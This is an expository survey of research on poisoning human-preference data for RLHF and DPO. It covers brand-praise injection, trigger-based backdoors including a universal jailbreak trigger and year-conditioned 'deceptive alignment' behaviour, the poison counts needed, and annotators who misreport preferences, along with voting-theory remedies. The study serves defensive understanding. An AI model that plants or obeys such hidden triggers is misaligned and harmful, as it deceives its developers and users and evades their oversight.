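In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested whether an attacker could make a chatbot praise or criticise a chosen subject by adding comparisons to public preference data. They ran 24 attacks, trying both praise and criticism of six subjects on two data sets. The subjects were Antifa, Coca Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell. The first data set, Stanford Human Preferences, has 349,000 training pairs of Reddit replies. The second, part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, has 44,000 comparisons in which people chose the more helpful of two chatbot answers.

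Each attack combined three kinds of poisoned comparison. For an attacker who wants praise for Coca Cola, they look like this:

| Winning answer | Losing answer | Intended lesson | Added to Stanford data | Added to HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises Coca Cola | An answer that lost in the original data | Mention the brand | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Praises Coca Cola | Criticises Coca Cola | Prefer praise to criticism | 750 | 500 |
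| An answer that lost in the original data | Criticises Coca Cola | Prefer silence to criticism | 750 | 500 |

The poisoned comparisons came to 1% of the Stanford data and 4.6% of HH-RLHF. The researchers used PaLM 2, a Google language model, to write poisoned answers similar to good answers already in the data, so that they would be hard to filter out. They also added the praising answers to the examples from which the chatbot first learned to write, where these answers made up 5.1% and 2.3% of the data.

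Baumgärtner and colleagues then tested the reward model on a comparison absent from its training data, between a poisoned answer and the answer that had originally won. On HH-RLHF, a clean reward model scored the poisoned answer higher in 22.2% of cases, and a poisoned model in 87.8%. On the Stanford data, the figure rose from 64.7% to 89.8%. Poisoning explains less of the final figure there, because even a clean model usually scored PaLM 2's prose above the best-rated Reddit reply. Accuracy on honest comparisons stayed at about 72% on both sets, as it had in most experiments with label flips.

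To train the chatbot, the researchers had it write 32 answers to each prompt, kept the highest-scoring one, and trained the chatbot on those answers. They did this three times. They counted an attack as successful if the mentions the attacker wanted became more common from round to round and reached at least 10% of answers. Of the 24 attacks, 18 succeeded. In ten of the 12 attacks meant to plant praise, at least 95% of the final answers contained it. Criticism was harder to plant, and in five attacks it appeared in no more than 3% of answers.

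Users would soon notice a chatbot that praises Shell in reply to nearly every question. Baumgärtner and colleagues acknowledge that the attack can be too aggressive and suggest that an attacker might restrict it to certain prompts.

Their experiments also show why poisoning the reward model may not be enough. A reward model can only choose among answers that the chatbot writes. Attacks always succeeded when the chatbot produced the planted mention in more than 5.3% of its answers before the rounds of selection began. But when the researchers had a clean reward model choose among the poisoned chatbot's answers, it rarely picked one with the planted mention until most of the answers contained it. The attack was strongest when the poison entered both stages, which developers can prevent by taking the data for each stage from a different source.

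### Hiding the effect behind a trigger

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train 21 open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on poisoned data. For their content injection task, they took 3% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF and had a language model work a mention of Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration into the winning answer. They also added the question "What do you think?" to the end of the prompt as a trigger, which gives the attacker a way to stay hidden. This method replaces records instead of adding them, but the attacker has the same freedom to write new text.

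The measure of success is how many percentage points more often a poisoned model mentions the subject than a model trained on clean data when the trigger is present. Averaged over the four subjects, this increase ranged from 0.7 points for Yi-1.5-9B to 82 for Qwen-1.5-14B. Without the trigger, the rate of mentions mostly changed by less than two points.

Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average increase in mentions grew from 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 78 at 14 billion, but in the Llama-2 family it fell from 67 points at 7 billion to 12 at 13 billion. The effect also varied widely by subject within a single model. With the same share of poisoned data, Llama-3-8B mentioned Trump 86 points more often but Tesla only 6 points more often. A developer who tested only one subject could easily misjudge how vulnerable the model is on another.

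The other task, alignment deterioration, degrades one quality of a model's answers when the trigger appears. Fu and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a data set with separate ratings of answers for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. In 5% of comparisons they swapped the winner and loser on one of these qualities and added the trigger, which amounts to a label flip with a new prompt. Helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points on their scale, depending on the model, while honesty never fell by more than 12.

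When Fu and colleagues changed the trigger from "What do you think?" to the out-of-place phrase "energy saving mode", the effect of the Tesla attack on Llama-3-8B rose from 6 points to 94. A natural phrase is harder to spot in the data, but apparently also harder for a model to distinguish from other text.

A poisoned model can also respond to triggers absent from its training data. In one experiment, the poisoned prompts gave the year as 2024 or 2025, and the clean ones gave it as 2022 or 2023. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for the clean years and 27 for the poisoned ones. For 2026 and 2027, which were not in the training data, it was 28 and 32. Fu and colleagues call this a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and badly afterwards. A simpler reading is that the model learned to respond to any year from 2024 onwards, which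 requires no tendency to deceive.

Fu and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned data, r, from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a curve to the frequency f of the planted mention. For Tesla on Llama-3-8B they obtained

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

According to the formula, small amounts of poison do very little and the effect then grows steeply, which seems to conflict with their conclusion that even a minimal amount can change a model's behaviour substantially. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the mention rate by about 4.2, but the rate starts at 0.06%. It would still be only 0.07% at 0.1% poison, about 4.5% at 3%, and almost 80% at 5%. The formula does not fit all cases equally well. For Trump on the same model, it predicts a mention rate above 100% at 3% poison.

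### Reversing a safety preference

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied a dishonest annotator who tries to plant a secret phrase that switches off a chatbot's safety training for any request. The annotator writes harmful prompts that end in the phrase and marks the more harmful of two answers as better. A language model writes the answers, so this attacker controls less than the one in *Best-of-Venom*. Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF by adding the phrase to some of the prompts and swapping their preferred and rejected answers.

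The reward model was much easier to corrupt than the chatbot. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons, about 212, cut the accuracy of a reward model with 7 billion parameters from 73% to 42.5% on prompts with the trigger, but did not reduce it on prompts without the trigger. After full RLHF, the trigger worked in chatbots with 7 and 13 billion parameters only when the attacker had poisoned about 5% of the data, or some 2,100 comparisons. Poisoning 3% was enough if the attacker concentrated on one harmful topic, but the effect then hardly extended to other topics. Rando and Tramèr considered 5% possibly impractical for a real attacker and called RLHF surprisingly robust.

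As in *Best-of-Venom*, this is probably because a poisoned reward model can promote a harmful answer only if the chatbot happens to write one during reinforcement learning. The attack also relied on the developer reusing the annotators' prompts at this stage, because otherwise the chatbot's prompts would not have contained the trigger.

### Tests on newer models

These experiments used models from 2022 to 2024. The closest thing to an update is *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models on the same harmlessness data. With DPO, an attacker needed to poison a smaller share of comparisons than Rando and Tramèr had found for RLHF. On the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, poisoning 1.5% of comparisons made the trigger work on 92.8% of harmful requests, and poisoning 2% made it work on all of them. An earlier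 attack may have needed even less. *SAFER* (2025) reports that Pathmanathan and colleagues planted a harmful trigger through DPO by poisoning 0.5% of comparisons.

However, Sanderson and colleagues found that poisoning 5% of the comparisons had almost no effect when training used a separate reward model. On all but the smallest model, the attack worked only if they had also poisoned the supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Rando and Tramèr had also left poisoned examples in that stage, but they say they did this for convenience and that the attack works without it, so the two results conflict. The newer result fits better with the evidence that a reward model cannot promote answers that the chatbot doesn't write.

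Poisoning only the fine-tuning data looked harmless when Sanderson and colleagues tested it. Even with 4% of the refusal examples poisoned, clean DPO afterwards reduced the trigger's success rate to zero. But poisoning 0.5% of those examples together with 1% of the preference comparisons raised it to 100%, so a developer who tests each stage separately could declare both safe. They present the combined attack as a budget of 1.5% divided between two stages, which understates the reduction in poisoned data because the set of refusal examples is much smaller. Half a percent is about 22 of the 4,500 refusal examples, but roughly 210 preference comparisons.

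Planting an opinion seems to remain difficult. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), the researchers poisoned 10% of comparisons so that the winning answer expressed a negative view of AI. After DPO, a Qwen model favoured the poisoned answer in 99.6% of the poisoned training pairs, up from 1.3%. But only a limited share of its answers to new prompts expressed that view. The researchers suggest that DPO rewards a difference in likelihood between two answers, so training can widen the difference by making the losing answer less likely, even if the poisoned answer remains too unlikely for the model to write.

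Longer training does not necessarily remove an attack's effect while the poison is still in the data. *DPOison-VL* (2026) reports that an attack on Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that takes images as well as text, persisted through five passes over data that was 8% poisoned, while accuracy on clean inputs stayed high.

The clearest change since 2023 is in how developers train models. Sanderson and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, such as checking whether a mathematical answer is correct, leaves this attacker nowhere to insert false preferences. They attribute the protection to GRPO, an algorithm often used for such training, but it comes from the source of the reward. *The Alignment Illusion* treats GRPO as open to attack when the reward model is learned. A system that learns what a society wants could not use this protection, because no rule can check whether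 a preference is correct. Every newer language model with a reported size in these experiments has 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

### How many comparisons an attacker has to add

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, approached the question mathematically. Their attacker wants the trained system to follow a target policy $\pi^\dagger$ and adds as few comparisons as possible:

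$$\min_{D}\;|D|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \big\|\pi^\dagger-L(\bar D\cup D,\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big\|_1\le\epsilon$$

Here $\bar D$ is the clean data, $D$ is the added data, and $L$ is the training process, which starts from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and returns a trained policy. The attacker knows all of these. Nika and colleagues assume that the reward model is linear in fixed features, that the policies are log-linear, and that the attacker can always find two answers with any desired difference in features. Yang and colleagues later used similar log-linear policies in their work on label flips.

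Under these assumptions the attacker can use many copies of a single well-chosen comparison. Let m be the gap in score between its winner and loser under the reward weights that the attacker wants, $\omega^\dagger$. Each copy then pulls training towards those weights with a strength of

$$\frac{m}{1+e^{m}}\;\le\;0.278$$

A poisoned comparison has little effect if the gap m is small, because the two answers barely differ in what the attacker cares about, or if m is large, because the model already agrees with the record and training gives it little weight. A comparison's pull is strongest at a gap of about 1.28, where it reaches 0.278. To find how many copies are needed, the attacker measures the opposing pull from the clean data and the penalty on large weights, then divides it by 0.278.

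In the worst case every clean comparison opposes the attacker as strongly as it can. For a system that gives one answer to each prompt, this leads to an upper bound for RLHF:

$$k_{\mathrm{RLHF}}\;\le\;\left\lceil\frac{\lambda\|\omega^\dagger\|^2+2n\,\|\omega^\dagger\|}{0.278}\right\rceil$$

where n is the number of clean comparisons and λ the strength of the penalty. With 40,000 clean comparisons and a $\|\omega^\dagger\|$ of 1, the bound is about 287,000, seven times the size of the clean data. That many comparisons would certainly be enough, but far fewer might also do.

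For DPO, Nika and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which no attacker can beat:

$$k_{\mathrm{DPO}}\;\ge\;\frac{\lambda\big(\|\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\|-\sqrt{\epsilon'}\big)^2}{0.278}-n$$

The weights $\theta^\dagger$ and $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ belong to the target and reference policies, and $\epsilon'$ is the permitted error. The size of the clean data enters the bound with a minus sign because the clean data might support the attacker's goal. With 40,000 clean comparisons, a λ of 1 and almost no permitted error, the bound is uninformative unless the target is more than about 106 units from the reference policy. The corresponding upper bound for DPO grows with n, as it does for RLHF.

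Nika and colleagues conclude that the farther the target lies from the reference policy, the more DPO resists the attack compared with RLHF. The size of this advantage depends on the penalties. If there is no clean data, the reward model and the policy use the same features, λ is 1, β is 0.1, and the target is 10 units away, the attack requires about 360 added comparisons against DPO and only four against RLHF. The formula for the best policy implies that $\omega^\dagger=\beta(\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so the attack on RLHF has to move the reward weights only a tenth as far as the attack on DPO has to move the policy weights. Since the penalty depends on the square of the distance, it is a hundred times as large for DPO. The difference would disappear if the developer divided λ by 100 for DPO.

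The experiments point in the opposite direction. Sanderson and colleagues needed far less poisoned data for DPO than for a separate reward model, and they cite an earlier study by Pathmanathan and colleagues that found the same ranking. The theory assumes that RLHF always finds the best policy for its learned reward model. In practice, reinforcement learning may never find the answers that a poisoned reward model would score highly, which protects the chatbot. Better training could therefore weaken this protection.

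### Why a few percent can be enough

Yang and colleagues take this theory to show that an attacker may have to add a large set of comparisons. That seems to conflict with experiments in which 1% to 5%, and sometimes less, was enough. Part of the conflict disappears because the bounds that grow with the clean data are upper bounds, which give the number of comparisons that is enough even in the worst case for the attacker.

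The rest of the difference between the theory and the experiments comes from the attackers' goals. In the theory, the attacker dictates the system's behaviour on all prompts, to within a small error, whereas the attacker in the experiments wants one change, such as praise for a brand, and doesn't care what else the chatbot does. Most honest comparisons have nothing to do with that change, so they do little to counteract it.

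A trigger takes this to the extreme. Imagine a linear reward model in which one feature equals 1 when the prompt contains the trigger and the answer does what the attacker wants, and 0 otherwise. It is 0 in every honest comparison, so the honest data does not affect its weight, and only the penalty holds the weight down. By the same reasoning as before, raising the weight to a takes

$$k=\frac{\lambda a^2}{0.278}$$

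added comparisons. With λ at 1 and a at 5, which would make the reward model favour the attacker's answer 99% of the time, this comes to about 90. The number is the same whether the clean data contains a thousand comparisons or a million. A real network has no feature that belongs to the trigger alone, so honest data would offer some resistance, but the calculation shows that a large clean data set does not by itself make every attack expensive.

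### Count against share

If this reasoning carries over to real models, reporting attacks as percentages can mislead, because a fixed number of poisoned records becomes a smaller share as the data grows. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted documents that taught a model to write gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

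Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, the attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether the data included 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. They did not study preference data or test whether an effect planted early in training survives realistic safety training. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the trigger's effect.

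For preference data, there is only indirect evidence on whether the share or the number of poisoned comparisons matters more. Rando and Tramèr found that the attack worked better with 5% poison and one pass of reinforcement learning than with 3% and two passes, and inferred that share matters more. But a second pass repeats the same prompts, so it is a poor substitute for new poisoned comparisons. In *Best-of-Venom*, 3,500 poisoned comparisons were added to the large data set (a 1% share) and 2,000 to the small one (4.6%), and the resulting reward models preferred planted answers at similar rates (89.8% and 87.8%). This hints that number matters more, but the two data sets differ in too many other ways to settle it. A proper test would keep the number of poisoned comparisons fixed while adding clean ones.

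Until someone runs that test, the best guess is that the answer depends on how much honest data bears on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants to reverse a city's view on a question that most residents answered has to outweigh those residents, so ten times as many residents would require about ten times as many false votes. An attacker who inserts a proposal that nobody else has compared, or hides the effect behind a trigger, faces few or no honest records, so a large number of contributors may do almost nothing to protect the city.

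## Participants who misreport their own preferences

A resident who is entitled to take part in a city's consultation can distort the result by giving answers they don't believe. Unlike someone who wants to wreck the consultation, they will answer truthfully whenever doing so gets them a better outcome. A designer can therefore try to remove the incentive to lie, instead of only limiting the damage.

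### When a false ranking pays

Three residents rank four plans for the town square. The city applies the Borda count, which here gives three points for first place, two for second and one for third.

| Resident | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Garden | Market | Playground | Car park |
| Ben | Market | Garden | Playground | Car park |
| Carla | Playground | Market | Garden | Car park |

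The market wins with 7 points, ahead of the garden with 6 and the playground with 5. Ana wants the garden. All three residents consider the car park the worst plan, but if Ana swaps it with the market, her second choice, on her ballot, the market drops to 5 points and the garden wins with 6.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, implies that changing the voting rule will not solve this problem in general. It covers every rule that picks a single winner from rankings without using chance, provided that at least three options can win and voters may hold any ranking. Under such a rule, either one particular voter always gets their favourite among the possible winners, or a voter can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking. Gibbard also proved a broader version for procedures that collect scores or other messages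 instead of rankings.

Each condition is necessary, because relaxing it allows a strategyproof rule. With only two options, majority voting is strategyproof, because a false vote can only help the option the voter likes less. If the question is how much to spend and everyone prefers amounts closer to their own ideal, picking the median answer is strategyproof. Drawing one ballot at random and following it is also strategyproof, although one person's eccentric vote may then determine the outcome for everyone.

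The theorem also doesn't establish how often lying helps a voter, or whether voters know enough to do it well. Ana had to guess how Ben and Carla would vote. If Ben had also lied, moving the garden to the bottom of his ballot and everything else up a place, the playground, which Ana and Ben both rank third, would have won with 6 points.

### Borda counting inside a reward model

The link between RLHF and the Borda count that An and Du rely on comes from Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They define the Borda count of an option a as its average chance of winning a comparison:

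$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal A}p(a,b)$$

where $\mathcal A$ is the set of options and $p(a,b)$ is the probability that a randomly chosen contributor prefers a to b. Their theorem says that Bradley-Terry scores put the options in exactly the order of their Borda counts. It assumes unlimited comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random, a separate score for every option, and a penalty on large scores that guarantees a unique solution.

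The reason becomes clear at the minimum of the loss, where the gradient for each option is zero. Writing $\hat u_a$ for the fitted score of a and c for a positive constant that comes from the penalty, this gives

$$\sum_{b\neq a}p(a,b)=\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma(\hat u_a-\hat u_b)+c\,\hat u_a$$

The left side measures how often the option wins. Apart from a constant, the right side is the same increasing function of the score for every option, so an option that wins more often must have a higher score.

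Ana's trick therefore also works on a reward model. If the residents compared every pair of plans instead of ranking them, her false ballot would amount to three false answers: playground over market, car park over market, and car park over playground. None of these involves the garden, which is the winning plan, so an auditor who checked only the comparisons involving the winner would find only honest answers.

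Siththaranjan and colleagues derived the theorem while studying hidden context, which is anything that affects people's answers but that the model never sees, such as who gave them. They imagine a company that trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its users. Most users come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and hurts the students who need the money. Everyone in this example answers truthfully, but a low-income student who understood the process would have a good reason to misreport their preferences by ranking whatever competes with the grant information below everything else.

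Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that annotators have an incentive to misreport, but their experiments do not test whether annotators act on it. Annotators usually see only a small part of the data and rarely know how others have answered, so lying is riskier for them than it was for Ana. The incentive is clearer on public leaderboards that rank chatbots by votes, where a developer's staff can vote.

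### One contributor against ten

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study contributors who care about the policy that comes out of training. Each of k contributors answers n comparisons, which the developer has fixed in advance. A contributor's preferences are a list of weights $\theta_i$ on known features of the options, and a liar answers as though they had different weights. Let $\mathcal D_i^*$ be contributor i's honest data, $\tilde{\mathcal D}_i$ their dishonest data, $\mathcal D_{-i}$ everyone else's data, and $J_i$ the value of a policy to contributor i. A training method $\hat\pi$ is strategyproof if

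$$\mathbb E\big[J_i(\hat\pi(\mathcal D_i^*,\mathcal D_{-i}))\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb E\big[J_i(\hat\pi(\tilde{\mathcal D}_i,\mathcal D_{-i}))\big]$$

for every contributor, every lie and every possible set of answers from the others. The averages are over the randomness in a contributor's choices. If lying can gain at most ε, the method is ε-strategyproof. Training methods that tolerate a certain share of corrupted records do not ask why someone corrupted them, whereas here the motive is the thing to change.

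Kleine Buening and colleagues show that existing methods can fail badly when a single participant lies. In their example, with numbers filled in, eleven residents choose between two plans. Plan A scores 0.99 for shade and 0 for everything else. Plan B scores 0 for shade, 0.1 for parking and 0.995 for blue paving. Ten residents care only about shade and the eleventh only about parking, each with a weight of 1, so nobody cares about the paving.

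A system that estimates each resident's weights and adds up the values would give plan A a total of 9.9 and plan B 0.1. The eleventh resident can make plan B win by claiming to care only about blue paving, with a weight of 10, which raises plan B's apparent total to 9.95. The liar gains 0.1, and each of the other ten residents loses 0.99. Exaggerating an interest in parking would not work, because plan B offers so little of it. More data would not prevent the manipulation, because the system has already learned the liar's reported preferences exactly.

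Participants who only choose between two options can still claim a weight of 10 by choosing consistently every time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who values one plan 0.99 more than another picks it only 73% of the time, while someone who values it 9.95 more picks it practically always. Someone with a sincere and very strong preference would make the same choices.

The attack works only because the Pessimistic Social Welfare method estimates a separate set of weights for each contributor and allows one contributor's weights to be as large as everyone else's combined. In a pooled data set, the eleventh resident would supply one eleventh of the comparisons, too few to outweigh ten people who agree. Scaling everyone's weights to the same length would also prevent the attack, but it would erase real differences in how much people care.

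Helping whoever is worst off doesn't remove the incentive to misreport either. MaxMin-RLHF chooses the policy that gives the least satisfied contributor the highest value, which rewards people for appearing dissatisfied. For example, suppose a contributor gets a value of 0.5 from a compromise and would get 0.75 from an alternative. The contributor pretends to dislike a feature of the compromise that they don't actually care about. Their apparent value from the compromise falls to zero, and the method switches to the alternative.

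### The price of removing every incentive

A designer might accept a somewhat worse policy in return for honest answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, the loss in welfare can be very large, where welfare is the average value of the policy to the contributors. With k contributors, any strategyproof method will in some cases achieve at most 1/k of the best possible welfare.

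The proof turns elections into preference-learning problems. Each candidate becomes an option with its own feature, and each voter becomes a contributor who puts a weight of 1 on their favourite, just under 1 on their second choice, and almost nothing on the rest. If the training method is strategyproof, it yields a strategyproof voting rule, so by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, either one contributor dictates the result or the method only ever chooses between the same two options.

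With ten contributors, the dictator's favourite may be worthless to the other nine, while the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favourite. The method then picks an option with a total value of 1 over one worth almost 10. A method restricted to two options can do even worse, because sometimes nobody wants either.

The bound also applies to randomized rules. Randomized strategyproof rules for rankings are lotteries over dictators and fixed pairs of options. Suppose each of the ten contributors has a different favourite but the same second choice, which everyone likes nearly as much. Any dictator's favourite has a total value of about 1, while the shared second choice has a total value of nearly 10. If many options could be the shared second choice, a lottery over fixed pairs can rarely select the right one.

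These are worst cases, and a real population may be nothing like them. But they rule out any general method that always both removes the incentive to lie and comes close to the best policy.

### What a median protects

The usual way around the theorem is to restrict the problem. Suppose five people report how strongly they want something as 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. The mean is 0.38 and the median is 0.3. If the last person reports 5.0 instead of 0.9, the mean rises to 1.2 and the median stays at 0.3.

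Whatever the fifth person reports, the other four reports keep the median between 0.2 and 0.3. If the fifth person's true value is 0.9, reporting it truthfully gives a median of 0.3, the closest result they can get. Exaggerating would not change the median, and reporting a value below 0.3 would move it further from 0.9.

Kleine Buening and colleagues build their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, on this idea. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a contributor's recorded choices most probable. The method proceeds in four steps:

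1. Estimate each contributor's weights from that contributor's comparisons alone.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the range of weights that the data leave plausible.
3. Take the median of the contributors' weights, feature by feature, for every combination of plausible weights.
4. Value each policy by the least favourable of these medians, and choose the policy with the highest value.

Step 4 is the pessimistic part, and it keeps the method from favouring a policy just because the data say little about it. With d features, the most that contributor i can gain by lying is, with probability at least 1 − δ,

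$$\text{gain}\;\le\;C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where C is a constant. The number $\kappa_i$ is large if contributor i's comparisons say little about some of the policies the system could choose. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per contributor halves the bound. It never reaches zero with finite data, because an estimation error can give a small weight the wrong sign, and a lie might exploit that.

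A second guarantee limits how far the policy falls short of the best one. With $k$ contributors who each answer $n$ comparisons, one term of the limit shrinks like $\sqrt{d/k}$ as more people contribute, and another grows like $k\sqrt{d/n}$. Going from 40 contributors to 400 would multiply the second term by ten. To prevent that increase, each person would have to answer about a hundred times as many comparisons, which would raise the total a thousandfold. This is an upper limit and the method may need fewer, but it suits a small, diligent pool of annotators better than a city where thousands of people answer a dozen questions each.

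### An assumption that turns features into separate votes

Both guarantees also require that the policies form a box (a hyperrectangle), meaning that the system must be able to set the average level of each feature independently of the others. It could then provide the maximum of every feature with a positive median weight and the minimum of every feature with a negative one. With perfect estimates, only the sign of each median would matter, so the method would amount to a majority vote for or against each feature. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not rule this out, because each vote has only two options.

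Real choices rarely form a box. A square has limited room, so more trees may mean fewer benches, and a chatbot's answer can't become more detailed and shorter at will. Without the assumption, a median can reward lying. Suppose a city must choose between two plans:

| | Trees | Seating |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Plan B | 0.75 | 0 |
| First resident's weights | 2 | 0.8 |
| Second resident's weights | 1 | 0.2 |
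| Third resident's weights | 1 | 1 |

The median weights are 1 for trees and 0.8 for seating. At these weights, plan A is worth 0.9 and plan B 0.75, so plan A wins. The first resident prefers plan B, which is worth 1.5 to them, compared with 1.4 for plan A. If they claim not to care about seating, its median weight falls to 0.2, plan A's value drops to 0.6 and plan B wins. A majority vote between the two plans would have given them no reason to lie.

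### What the median costs a minority

A median resists exaggeration because it doesn't depend on how far extreme reports lie from the middle, but this also makes it insensitive to sincere strong preferences. In the college admissions chatbot example, if 80 of 100 students put a weight of −0.1 on information about the grant and 20 put a weight of 1 on it, the mean weight is 0.12, so including the information would do more good than harm overall. But the median is −0.1, so the chatbot leaves it out. It would still do so if the 20 students' weights were 100 instead of 1.

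The same numbers show a gap in the welfare guarantee. Kleine Buening and colleagues' proof relies on the median approaching the mean as the number of contributors grows, which happens when preferences spread evenly around the middle but not when they are lopsided. In this example, the median and the mean would stay 0.22 apart however many students took part, so the method would not approach the best policy.

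A rule that uses only reports cannot distinguish a student who needs the grant from one who is pretending to. A designer who suspects widespread exaggeration has good reason to use the median. But where a few people have much more at stake than the rest, the median may do more harm than the exaggeration it prevents.

### RLHF when contributors cannot exaggerate

Standard RLHF, which pools everyone's comparisons, is strategyproof under one unusual condition. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) assume that people's preferences are linear in fixed features, as Kleine Buening and colleagues do, and that the system will face the same mix of questions after training as during it.

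Under these assumptions, they prove that the trained model has the same average effect on each person's welfare as picking a contributor at random for each question and giving that contributor's answer. This holds because training sets the gradient to zero, which makes the model's choices match the contributors' choices on average over the features, and welfare depends only on those averages.

Now suppose that an honest contributor always names the option they prefer, however slight the preference. A contributor can then lie only by naming the other option. Under the random procedure, lying makes the answer they like less more likely on that question and gains them nothing on any other, so they do best by answering honestly.

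The result changes if honest answers are noisy, because contributors can again exaggerate by always picking the option they prefer. If one of ten equal contributors always picks an option that they would honestly pick 73% of the time, the chance that the procedure gives that answer rises by 2.7 percentage points. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that exaggerating always helps the contributor in this setting, and that there is no best lie because a stronger exaggeration always helps slightly more. But people who are nearly certain have little to gain, since someone who honestly picks their preferred option 95% of the time can raise that rate by at most 5 percentage points.

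This is consistent with Kleine Buening and colleagues' finding that existing RLHF methods are not strategyproof, since their contributors can choose how strong a preference to fake. It is also consistent with the 1/k bound. When each contributor has the same share of the answers on every question, the procedure is a random dictatorship, one of the few kinds of rule that the impossibility theorems allow. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that any random dictatorship achieves an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare in some populations. This can happen when a few people with a strong preference oppose a large majority with a weak one.

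One study estimated individual preferences from people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, with 2,387 annotators judging the chatbot answers. Random dictatorship, a strategyproof rule that follows the preferences of one randomly chosen participant, lost only a limited part of the best achievable welfare in all four domains. However, it would have left some of the chatbot annotators worse off than a system that chose at random. These figures measure how much welfare a strategyproof rule would lose, not how many people lie, because the estimates assume that the recorded choices were honest.

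Ana could benefit from lying despite this result, even with no noise in her answers, because the city built only the plan with the highest score. Wojtowicz and colleagues' model instead keeps choosing between pairs of options at random, with the probabilities it has learned. A chatbot can fall anywhere between these cases. If training has a drift penalty of β = 1 and the starting model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the ideal policy reproduces the Bradley-Terry probabilities. With β at 0.1, a 55% preference becomes an 88% chance of giving that answer. The closer a system comes to always choosing the top-scoring option, the less this theorem protects it from lies like Ana's.

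### Charging people for their influence

Payments are another way to encourage honest reporting. The best-known scheme is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, in which participants state how much each option is worth to them. The system picks the option with the highest total and charges each person for the loss their participation causes the others.

Suppose the garden is worth €50 to Ana, and the market is worth €20 each to Ben and Carla. The garden wins by €50 to €40, and Ana pays the €40 that the others lose. If Ben claimed €35 instead, the market would win by €55 to €50, and he would have to pay what Ana and Carla lose because of his claim. Their combined value would fall from €50 with the garden to €20 with the market. Ben would therefore pay €30 for something he values at €20, losing €10 by lying.

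The scheme fails if people collude. If Ben and Carla each claim €60, the market wins with €120. It would still win if either dropped out, so neither has changed the result alone and both pay nothing. One person with two accounts could do the same. VCG also measures preferences in money, which can give a rich resident's mild wish more weight than a poor resident's urgent need. Fewer people would probably take part in a city's consultation if the city charged them for influencing it.

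Researchers have adapted VCG to RLHF, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real applications and designed their median to work without them. They also describe a scheme by Hao and Duan that collects feedback in sequence and rewards the most accurate contributor with more influence over time. This suits questions with right and wrong answers, but a sincere minority preference isn't an inaccurate estimate of the majority's.

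An and Du describe auctions in which a neural network learns the prices. During training, a search algorithm looks for each bidder's most profitable lie, and the network is penalized for the amount the bidder would gain from it. The search can miss the best lie, so a more thorough search may later find profitable lies in an auction that seemed to have none during training. Other designs structure the network so that bidders have no incentive to lie, which gives firmer guarantees but limits the rules it can learn. Researchers have also tried to certify that trained networks are strategyproof, but so far only in restricted settings.

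### Paying people for answers that match

Peer prediction pays contributors according to how their answers relate to other people's. It is meant for questions whose true answer nobody can look up, which makes it attractive for eliciting preferences. The simplest version pays people whenever they agree with a randomly chosen peer, but this gives anyone with an unusual view an incentive to hide it.

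A better version pays more for matching on a rare answer. Suppose the designer expects 20% of people to prefer the garden and 80% the market. A match pays €1 divided by the answer's expected share, which is €5 for the garden and €1.25 for the market. Someone who prefers the garden will probably think that preference is a little more common than the designer does, say 25%. They then expect to earn €1.25 on average from an honest answer and about €0.94 from a false one. Someone who prefers the market and puts its share at 81% also expects to earn more by being honest, about €1.01 instead of €0.95.

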